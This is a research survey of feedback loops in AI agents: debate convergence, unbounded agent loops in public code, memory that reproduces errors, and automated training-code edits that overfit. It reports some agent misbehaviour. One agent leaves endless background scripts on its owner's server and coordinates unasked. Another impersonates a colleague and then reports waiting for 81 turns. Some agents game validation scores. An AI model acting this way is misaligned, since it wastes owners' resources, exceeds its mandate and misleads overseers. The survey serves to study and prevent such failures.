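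Ko and Geiping report that each model, when debating a copy of itself, ends up in its own region. Part of their evidence is a score that divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings by the spread of the model's own endings. The scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat anything above 1 as separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points always includes the spread of both. The squared distance between the centres of neighbouring groups, which excludes those spreads, is only 0.3 to 1.1 times a model's own spread, so the groups could overlap a lot.

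Another measure, the silhouette score, supports a weaker version of the claim. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to others. Ko and Geiping got a score of 0.07 when they grouped the endings by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The model therefore matters more than the topic, but each model's endings are only loosely grouped. For four of the seven models, the final replies on different topics were further apart than the first replies had been.

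The style of the conversations changed more consistently. Another language model scored agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few. Over the same span, the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%, and vocabulary became less varied. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up praising each other's dedication in nearly identical messages, with almost no argument left.

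Ko and Geiping then tested what could move the endings. The overall pattern remained when they removed the assigned sides and simply asked both models to discuss the topic. Selected debates repeated with new random seeds ended in similar regions. Changing the partner had a clear effect. Across 17 pairs of different models, the two endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated its own copy. They were 68% closer for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly farther apart for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash.

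One model often influenced its partner more than the partner influenced it. On a scale from 0 (a model ends up where it would have with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ends up where its partner usually does), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and Nemotron 0.59. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. So a second model can bring in something new, but it may simply replace one set of habits with another.

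### From closed loops to research pipelines

These closed loops have no experiment that can fail and no score for choosing what to keep, so they show which way models drift without such checks. The AI Scientist gets error messages and measurements that can contradict what the model wrote, so an automated research system need not end up with its own version of the lighthouse.

A task alone doesn't provide that push. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Opus 4 had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. An instruction at the top of a conversation sets out what the model should do, but it provides no check on whether the latest message does it.

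Some stages of a research pipeline are close to closed loops because most of what the model reads is its own writing. This happens when it extends an archive of ideas before any experiment has run, or revises a draft several times. Wang and colleagues found that repeatedly polishing paragraphs produced even stronger two-step cycles than paraphrasing them did (0.86 compared with 0.80). A pipeline that keeps polishing its paper may therefore be alternating between two wordings while appearing to make progress.

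Even a good external check protects only what it measures. In the picture loop, a program could go back a step whenever the prime minister disappeared from the picture. He would then stay in every picture, but the newspaper behind him could still turn into a library. Similarly, checking that the code runs can keep a research system's code working while its ideas become more alike.

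## Agents that never stop: missing limits in deployed code

The picture loops and model conversations ended because the experimenters had fixed the number of rounds in advance. A deployed agent has such a limit only if someone wrote one into its code or its framework supplies one. A model that repeats a sentence within one answer eventually reaches the answer's length limit, but a scaffold can keep starting new calls.

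In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for infinite agentic loops, which they define as feedback paths that keep triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. Calls to a model, a tool or another agent count as costly. An action is state-growing if it adds to something the next round reads, such as the message history. "Infinite" refers to what the code allows, so a program with such a loop may still stop after two rounds nearly every time.

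Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build scaffolds, already offer limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, for example, and the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Developers sometimes omit these settings, disable them, or put them where they don't limit the loop.

### A web search with no last round

One of the faulty loops is in the open-source project bisheng, in the code that sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The code sends the message history to the model, and a status field in the reply shows whether the model has finished or is requesting a tool. If the model requests a web search, the code appends the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back to the model, which can then request another search. The code sets no maximum number of searches and no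 time limit, so the loop ends only when a reply contains no tool request.

The code contains a break statement, which runs when the model requests any other tool. But it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the requests in one reply. If the reply contained only that request, the outer loop calls the model again with the same history.

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts. After ten empty answers in a row, the history ends with ten copies of that message. The planner in a third project, LiteRAG, keeps requesting a plan until the program can read and accept one. It discards the error message each time and, unlike The AI Scientist's repair loop, has no limit on attempts.

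### Does the limit cover the loop?

Searching the code for loop statements would miss many of these cases. In LangGraph, for instance, developers describe a workflow as steps connected by arrows, and the library runs it. An arrow from the tool step back to the model step creates a loop even though the project's code contains no "while" or "for".

Hou and colleagues therefore built an analyser that first translates each project into a common representation. The labels for model calls, loops, history updates, exits and limits don't depend on whether the developer used LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK. The analyser then builds a graph of which parts can lead to which others and looks for groups of parts that can all reach one another. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and if going round it costs money or makes the stored state grow.

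The last step is to check whether a bound covers the whole path. Suppose a writing agent may take 20 turns per draft, and an evaluator sends each draft back until it is good enough. Every rejection gives the writer 20 new turns, so after 50 rejections it could have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit. A limit on rejections, or on turns across all drafts, would cover the path. The analyser also doesn't count an exit as a bound if the model's output controls it, as in bisheng.

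This process flagged 340 loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then examined the relevant code and filtered out all but 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with limits that the analyser had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Of the confirmed cases, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

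The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched, but the true share with this fault is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they checked the alerts of two other detectors. Two more runs of the GPT-5.5 filter on the same 340 loops kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. The analyser also supports only Python and eight frameworks.

The 0.7% figure also doesn't measure how often loops run away in use, because static analysis examines code without running it. The model in bisheng may nearly always stop after a search or two. The study leaves out loops that have a limit but make no real progress. For example, it wouldn't flag an agent that spends all 50 of its turns rereading one file.

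### What a runaway loop costs

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the scaffold resends the whole history every time. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the hundredth 200,000. The total input over n turns is

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2,

which comes to 10.1 million tokens for 100 turns. If each call read only the newest 2,000 tokens, the total would be 200,000, about a fiftieth as much.

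The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 200 turns would use 40.2 million tokens, and a limit of 50 turns would keep the total to 2.55 million. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If resent tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100 turns would cost as much as 1.19 million ordinary tokens, still about six times the price of the new text alone.

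The model's maximum context length can end such a loop by accident. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the 101st call would not fit, and the program might crash. Compaction makes each call cost less, but it also removes this stop, so the loop can go on indefinitely.

### Nine days of messages

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to start endless loops in agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to chat, email, files and scheduled jobs. They got the idea when two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other. The agents' owner shut one down, then learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages. A long exchange between agents therefore does not by itself show that the agents are sustaining it.

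In February 2026, the researchers made four deliberate attempts with two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. In the first, they told Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped, as it should have.

They then told Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, reported that the setup was complete, and ended its turn. When a researcher proposed doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly warned about wasted resources, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

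The third attempt was a conversation between the agents. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The researchers succeeded on the fourth attempt, when they told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other without being asked, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

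A total of 60,000 tokens is very little for nine days. The loop in the calculation above would pass it on its eighth call, although the 60,000 may not include resent history. The scripts the agents left on the owner's server are a more serious problem. A limit on turns per run would not have stopped the scripts, because they keep running after the agent's turn ends. It probably would not have stopped the conversation either, because each new message can start another short run.

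The nine-day exchange depended on an explicit instruction to keep replying, so it doesn't show how often agents get into such exchanges by themselves. But these exchanges do occur without that instruction. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found circular exchanges between agents across seven multi-agent frameworks.

### Two agents, two counters

Limits on individual agents can fail when agents hand work to each other. Suppose agents A and B may each take 20 turns per run. A works on a task for 12 turns, gets stuck, and passes it to B. B tries for 9 turns and passes it back, which starts a new run of A with its turn counter at zero. The two can continue like this forever without either exceeding its limit.

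Agents can also keep delegating a task without any of them doing it. *LCM*, a 2026 paper on managing agents' contexts, describes an agent that gives its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which then does the same. The system in *LCM* therefore requires a sub-agent to state which part of the job it is handing off and which part it will still do itself before it can delegate further. Its developers saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, even without a limit on the length of the chain. But the model writes both statements, so a sub-agent could keep some trivial part and pass on the rest.

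A shared budget limits the agents regardless of what they write. Suppose the task above starts with 100 turns. A uses 12 and passes the remaining 88 to B, which uses 9 and returns 79. Together they cannot use more than 100 turns, however often they hand the task back and forth.

Enforcing a spending limit is easy on one computer but harder across several. Suppose a parent agent gives a worker 30 credits, the worker finishes the job, and its reply gets lost. The parent assumes the worker has failed and gives another worker 30 credits for the same job, which then uses 60 credits instead of 30. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that prevents such overspending by letting only one agent hold each credit at a time. Before each action, the agent has to reserve the most credit the action could use. The reservation carries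 an identifier, so the system can recognize a repeated message as the same action. Spending stayed within the budget in tests that included crashes, duplicate messages and network failures.

### Noticing that nothing has changed

A budget limits the damage from a stuck run, but the agents may still waste all of it. Checking whether anything has changed can end the run sooner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends capping the number of steps, for example at 50, and checking whether the agent is repeating tool calls and whether its state has changed over the last several steps.

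The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks for repeated tool calls. It converts each call and its arguments into a short fingerprint and compares the 20 most recent fingerprints, which catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The existing limits caught those loops only much later.

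But repeating a call is often sensible. A programmer runs the same test after every edit because the result may have changed. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so a rule that ended a run at the first repetition would stop many runs that would have succeeded. Comparing results as well as calls helps avoid this. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* documentation, one of its guards ends a run if the tool, arguments and result are all the same as before. But that guard becomes active only after a compaction and retry, and the more general loop detection is off by default. A check for exact matches would also miss an exchange like the one between Ash and Flux, in which each message raised a new question.

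*AgentLoop* (2026) describes a controller for such cases that estimates whether another round would add information and whether another tool call would fill a gap in the evidence. This could catch a loop whose wording keeps changing, but it is harder to get right than comparing fingerprints, because useful exploration can also go several rounds without finding anything.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The simpler check, for unchanged state, could have ended the run much earlier, but it would not have gotten the question to Alex.

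Detecting a loop doesn't always stop it. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing genetic data that tended to repeat a tool call after finishing its task. When the scaffold detected this, it prompted the model to write a summary instead. That ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached the limit on calls.

The cause of a loop can also remain after the loop is interrupted. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It found repeated steps in 33 and judged that a rule for ending stalled runs could have addressed the fault in 38, although nobody reran the agents to check. One of the systems, Magentic-One, already had a coordinating agent that checked for loops and often detected them. But the new plans typically changed the next action and kept the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so the agents soon got stuck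 again in a different way. Returning to an earlier state after a stall, as some program-search systems do, would have the same weakness if that state already contained the mistake.

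## Agent memory that brings old errors back

Ending a stuck run clears its conversation, but the agent's mistakes can still reach later tasks if the scaffold saved them. Many agents have a memory, a store of text from earlier tasks that the scaffold searches before each new one. Typically, an embedding model converts each task description into a list of numbers. The scaffold finds the past tasks whose numbers are closest to the new task's and copies their entries into the context. These entries can change the agent's behavior from task to task without retraining.

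An agent's memory can hold records and rules. A record describes an earlier run: the task, the agent's actions and observations, and usually whether it succeeded. A rule is a conclusion that a model drew from records. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen tries to heat a tomato, and nothing happens because it never picked the tomato up. A model that reads this record might write "pick things up before heating them" or "the microwave is broken". Both rules fit what happened, but only the first is true. A later agent that reads the record can reach a different conclusion, while one that gets only the second rule will probably avoid the microwave.

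### Agents imitate what they retrieve

Even accurate records can spread errors, because agents copy the behavior they find in them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicts a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored runs and then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following.

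They compared four policies for what to store, with these success rates:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last policy, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, did best everywhere, but a deployed agent seldom has an answer key. The language-model judge was much less strict. On the hospital tasks it approved about 1,780 runs, although the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half the approved runs must have been wrong. Even so, the agent did more than twice as well with the judge's selection as when it stored everything. On the driving tasks, the agent did worse with the judge's selection than when it stored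 nothing new.

To measure how much copying past errors hurt performance, Xiong and colleagues compared each driving agent with a variant that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path instead of the agent's own. The gap between the two widened over time when the agent stored every run or every approved run. With the strict filter, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

The effect of deleting records also depended on the evaluator. One policy deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it several times and the resulting runs had scored poorly on average. With the strict evaluator, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on the hospital tasks and from 63.3% to 67.7% on the network tasks. With the language-model judge, success on the network tasks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's mistakes led the policy to delete useful records. Deleting rarely retrieved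 records was safer, and cut the strictly filtered hospital memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

### How a deleted rule comes back

According to Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, a false rule can persist after it is deleted. They call this error reproduction.

Suppose an agent opens every cabinet before heating a mug, and the run succeeds. A model that summarizes the run stores the rule "open all the cabinets first". The scaffold retrieves the rule for later heating tasks, so the agent opens the cabinets in those too. Usually this only wastes steps, and many of those runs succeed. When the model next looks for what successful runs have in common, it finds that the agent opened the cabinets and writes the same rule again. Each successful run under the rule adds a record in its favour, much as each draw from Pólya's urn adds a ball of the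 drawn colour. Deleting the original rule leaves the runs it influenced in memory, along with any other rules the model derived from them.

Wang and colleagues break this down into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the model, when it writes a new rule, reads a run in which the agent had seen a harmful rule. Let α be the chance that it then writes a harmful rule itself, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

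q × α × η.

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, which are invented values, the probability is 18% each time the model writes a rule. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the old records, so q can stay high. The loop stops if any factor falls to zero, for example if the system ignores all the affected runs or rejects every harmful new rule. Deletion alone is therefore not enough, but better maintenance could work if the system can tell which rules are harmful.

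We know from that argument what remains after a deletion, but not how often it causes problems. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in their logs. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules written from runs where the agent had seen a flagged rule were more likely than other rules to be flagged, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points.

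Hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. Agents retrieve rules about hard tasks mostly when they face hard tasks, so those rules and any new ones written from the same tasks look harmful even if they are true. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes for these rates and describe the result as an association. They have not shown that inherited errors caused the failures, though it is plausible.

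### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores every run with its outcome but no rules. For each new task, the system can show the agent a few similar records unchanged. It can also have a model extract action patterns or a higher-level strategy from successes, or write warnings from failures. The system discards this guidance when the task ends.

To choose among the four options, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each option by

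average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of tasks it looked up and n is how many of them used that option. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the guidance needed an extra model call, and more similar and more recent tasks count for more. The square root favours options the system has rarely tried. If all ten tasks count equally, an option with two successes in two tries and an extra call each time scores 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. Showing plain records, with three successes in four tries, scores 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13.

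Wang and colleagues tested this on three text-based benchmarks: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They used three open models: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents using Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of test tasks. Agents with stored records alone reached 53.5%, but those with both records and rules reached only 49.3%, and those with rules alone 49.0%. A basic agent without memory averaged 40.6%, so even the stored rules helped overall.

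Stored rules can make a weak model perform much worse. ExpeL, an earlier method that stores them, raised Qwen's success rate on household tasks from 70.4% without memory to 88.0% but lowered Llama's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Anti-Persistence reduced model calls only slightly. It used an average of 9.3 calls per test task, compared with 9.5 for records alone, 9.5 for records and rules together, and 10.2 for rules alone. Records alone needed fewer calls than Anti-Persistence in five of the nine combinations. A low count can also mean that an agent is failing. On the science tasks, Llama with records and rules made only 1.15 calls per task and succeeded on 7.2%, so it was probably giving up almost immediately.

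The most direct test of storage took the same kind of temporary guidance and kept it for later tasks. On household tasks, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen. On shopping tasks, it fell from 46.3% to 34.0% for Llama and from 54.0% to 47.3% for Qwen. This is good evidence that storing the guidance hurt these agents, but the results don't show whether the harm came from error reproduction or from retrieving the same bad rule again.

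Other tests suggest that the remedy needs careful tuning. Wang and colleagues varied three settings in tests with Qwen: how many records the system retrieves, how many past outcomes it looks up, and how quickly it discounts old ones. The default settings performed best every time. On household tasks, all eight alternatives still beat an agent with records alone, which scored 84.4%. On shopping tasks, all eight fell below that agent's 50.7%, so the advantage there depends on the exact settings. Choosing among the four options did better than always using one kind of written guidance or picking at random.

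Pruning and filtering the rules gave mixed results. AutoRefine, which deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-used rules every two rounds, averaged 46.7%, slightly below the agent that stored rules without pruning. AutoRefine also writes and retrieves rules differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. In a separate shopping test, having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule before storage raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding those vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

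Xiong and colleagues found that storing every run hurt performance, while the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests did better when their memory also included failed runs. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues labelled each run with its outcome. Without a label, a failed run looks like an example to follow, but with one it can serve as a warning. The benchmark supplied those labels, so they were an external check. An agent that has to judge its own success could label a bad run as a good one.

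### Notes that shrink

Other systems benefit from storing rules. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) drew rules of thumb from 244 tasks in a simulated phone environment and reported more reliable performance on new tasks with different contacts, files and calendars. Wang and colleagues also tested individual rules on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. Agents completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately false ones. The false rules lowered the total by only one task, so the benefit of correct rules is the clearer result.

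But a model can also lose correct rules when it rewrites its notes. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step. After 60 steps on AppWorld, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model reached with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Captions in the picture loop lost some detail every round, but here a single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

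Repeated rewriting can also make instructions generic. Zhang and colleagues cite work on prompts for writing software tests, where successive versions kept converging on sentences like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such an instruction is correct but omits everything specific to the program.

One remedy is to store notes as separate items. One model attempts the task, a second looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third turns these into short new items. Ordinary code then adds the items to the list, so no single model call can overwrite the rest. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent, and the system removes near-duplicates by comparing their embeddings. This method outperformed the others tested by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

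Storing notes as separate items keeps both true and false rules from being lost by accident. The counts of how often each item helped are meant to reveal the false rules, but the model that attempts the task also decides which items helped, so the system is partly correcting itself. The gains suggest that this worked well enough on these tasks, where the model could also see whether its code ran.

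### Sessions that never reset

Some agents carry the whole conversation and all their files from one task to the next. Romain Froger and colleagues studied such agents in *No Reset*, which Voss (2026) describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 (tasks in simulated phone apps) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), into sequences of tasks within one continuous session. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as context, files and earlier errors accumulated. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks made the agents more reliable, and the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks they had not trained on. Voss does not give the size of these effects. Chen (2026) proposes a similar form of training that alternates between solving tasks and updating the agent's context.

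Unfinished or faulty files left from earlier work can cause errors even in a new conversation. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave three agents tasks they had already solved from a clean start, but had them inherit earlier work. They failed 62% to 81% of the time. The inherited work probably didn't cause all of those failures, since an agent that solves a task once from a clean start can fail it on a second clean attempt.

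Agents can still save time by keeping all their earlier work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout, while the other started afresh on every problem. Hidden tests scored their solutions on a 100-point scale.

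A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with persistent sessions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Part of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner, because agents without one scored zero. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier with a persistent session. Qin and colleagues also gave agents lessons from earlier tasks, either relevant or shuffled. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result.

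Whether to reset may depend on the quality of what the agent has accumulated. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reset the environment once partway through. This helped on tasks where agents had done badly without a reset and hurt where they had done well. But the comparison grouped tasks by the same no-reset results it used as the baseline. Unusually good or bad runs tend to be followed by more typical ones, so some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect. Agents also took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, which may leave them less chance to notice an old error.

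### Forgetting what failed

An agent that discards its history forgets what didn't work. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes agents that see a command fail and soon try a nearly identical one, or diagnose an error and later treat it as new. This happens even within a single task, when the earlier failure is still in a long context. To avoid such repetition, some program-search systems keep a permanent record of failed ideas, and some systems that edit training code block near-duplicate edits.

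Meta's solution is a second agent that regularly reads the most recent steps and maintains a structured memory. It stores stable facts, such as file paths and requirements, separately from what the first agent tried and what happened. It can change these entries only through a fixed set of operations, which limits the damage from a careless rewrite. After each update, it sends the first agent a short reminder or sends nothing, because too many reminders use up tokens and distract from the current work. The Decoder reports better scores on two benchmarks.

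How an agent records a failure affects whether it tries again. A download that failed because a server was down may work an hour later. If the agent's memory contains the command and the error message, the agent can tell that retrying is reasonable. If the memory contains only "downloads don't work here", the agent may never retry and so never learn that the rule is wrong.

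## Automated edits to training code: many changes, few ideas

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) records each failed experiment as a single line in a log. A coding agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. The edited version trains for five minutes on one GPU. A script that the agent may not change then measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of text it hasn't seen (lower is better). The agent keeps an edit only if the score improves. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

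The agent reads both the edited file and the log before its next attempt, so both feed back into its later edits. *ConflictGuide* (2026) describes the public version as a single sequence of edits focused on the validation score, so the loop provides no way to tell whether an improvement holds beyond that score.

Some improvements do carry over to other models. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's own agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated tuning that AI labs have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code it likes and learn from earlier experiments. A study by He and colleagues measured what the agent actually does with that freedom over several hundred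 steps.

### Four tasks and three kinds of test

The study ran such loops on four tasks, each with three separate sets of test data:

| What the agent edits | In-loop score | Audit | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a 124-million-parameter language model | Loss on validation text | Text prediction on LAMBADA and C4 | Text prediction on WikiText-103 |
| Instruction training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama | Win rate on 500 Alpaca prompts | MMLU (knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions) | Win rate on 500 Dolly instructions |
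| Maths training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | Accuracy on GSM8K | ARC-Easy (science questions) and MATH-500 | SVAMP (maths word problems) |
| A prompt program for a 3-billion-parameter Llama | Accuracy on ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |

The model that proposes edits receives only the in-loop score. In some versions of the loop, a separate component reads the audit score every ten iterations and may undo edits based on it. No part of any loop reads the blind score, which the researchers compute once, after the run ends.

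Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits in the main runs, and GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B did so in a repeat of the instruction task. He and colleagues ran each setting three times with different random seeds, or five times for the first task. They tracked variety over 500 iterations and made their main comparisons at iteration 300.

### Different lines, same kind of change

They measured variety in several ways. The simplest is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one code change into another, scaled by length. They averaged it over every pair of the 20 most recently accepted code changes. A loop scores high if it keeps changing different lines in different words.

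Another measure uses the one-sentence description of purpose that comes with each edit. A program clusters these descriptions by their embeddings, and the score is the number of clusters that have recently gained a member.

For the last measure, He and colleagues sorted edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the architecture or the data. They derived the kinds from 187 edits in other systems' logs and fixed them before starting their own runs. If a share p of the last 20 accepted edits belongs to a given kind, the entropy is

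H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the kinds. It is zero when all 20 edits are of one kind. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally common kinds that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

Over 500 iterations, edit distance barely changed on all four tasks, while the number of clusters fell by 50 to 70%. On the instruction task, entropy dropped from 1.76 at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds of change to 3.3. Edit distance stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, so anyone monitoring it alone would have missed the loss of variety.

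The edits show this more clearly. In one run on the first task, the agent adjusted an optimizer setting at iteration 14, replaced the normalization layers at 27, doubled the length of the training sequences at 39 and added dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) at 51. Between iterations 250 and 290, it was adjusting numerical settings. It raised the warm-up period, over which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from 200 steps to 240, and 32 iterations later lowered it to 220. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits on this task changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings.

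A language model helped to produce some of these measurements, so they could reflect its biases. But a simple program that inspected the code changes directly found that optimizer and schedule edits made up 71% of edits late in a run, close to the 74%. Entropy also fell, from 1.72 to 1.21, in a set of 300 edits that three people labelled by hand. The cluster count is a little less reliable, since it could fall just because a loop accepts fewer edits late in a run. Entropy doesn't have that problem, because it always covers 20 accepted edits.

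### Why the loop narrows

He and colleagues propose that three factors compound one another. Models' training data contains far more learning-rate adjustments than custom loss functions, so models suggest them more often. Small adjustments also pass the acceptance test more reliably than new architectures, which might help a lot but often make things worse. Finally, the accepted edits go into the history that the model reads before its next proposal.

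Suppose, for illustration, that the model proposes four schedule changes for every architecture change, and that the loop accepts 30% of the schedule changes and 10% of the architecture changes. The history then contains twelve accepted schedule changes for every accepted architecture change. A model that continues the pattern in this history will propose schedule changes even more often.

This resembles the urn from the beginning of the report, except that one colour starts with an advantage. Here, the advantage goes to familiar and reliable kinds of edit, so the kind that comes to dominate may not contain the largest improvements. This account is plausible but only a sketch. Hiding the history from the model would directly test how much the third step contributes.

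Narrowing could also be harmless. Once an agent has settled on an architecture, perhaps it should adjust the learning rate. To tell whether the narrowing is harmless, one has to check whether the late gains are real.

### Gains that stay inside the loop

On the first task, 300 iterations reduced the in-loop loss by 0.142 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error). On the audit texts the reduction was 0.058. The ratio is

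0.058 / 0.142 = 0.41,

so 41% of the gain carried over. On the other three tasks the figures were 46%, 38% and 49%, which means that the in-loop score overstated the independent gain by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

The audits use different benchmarks from the loop, so a low ratio might only mean that the benchmarks measure different things. He and colleagues tested this with edits whose value they already knew. Twelve improvements from published training recipes had an average ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.11 for eight edits designed to help only on the development data, such as answer formats tuned to its questions. The ratio seems to separate real improvements from those that help only on the development data, at least when the cases are this clear-cut.

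They also ran a loop that draws edits at random from a fixed collection of 200, all written by the model at the first iteration. Its ratios were much better, from 0.74 to 0.81, but it gained only about half as much in the loop. Multiplying the ratio by the in-loop gain gives the audited gain. On the first task, random edits improved the audit loss by 0.057, against 0.058 for the agent that adapted its proposals to the results. On the other tasks, they achieved 81 to 93% of the agent's audited gain. The agent's advantage from reading its own history was therefore almost entirely in the score it could see.

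That comparison is a bit unfair to the agent, though. The gap widens as a run goes on, so a loop that has gained half as much has had less opportunity to overfit. Comparing the two at the same in-loop gain would show how much of the difference comes from adaptation and how much from the agent having made more progress.

Similar loops don't always overfit. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, in some cases for several hundred iterations. Scores on held-out data stayed close to the validation scores. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a new model beat the best so far. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In that setup, 38 of 102 checkpoints did more than 10% better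 on the validation data than on the held-out data.

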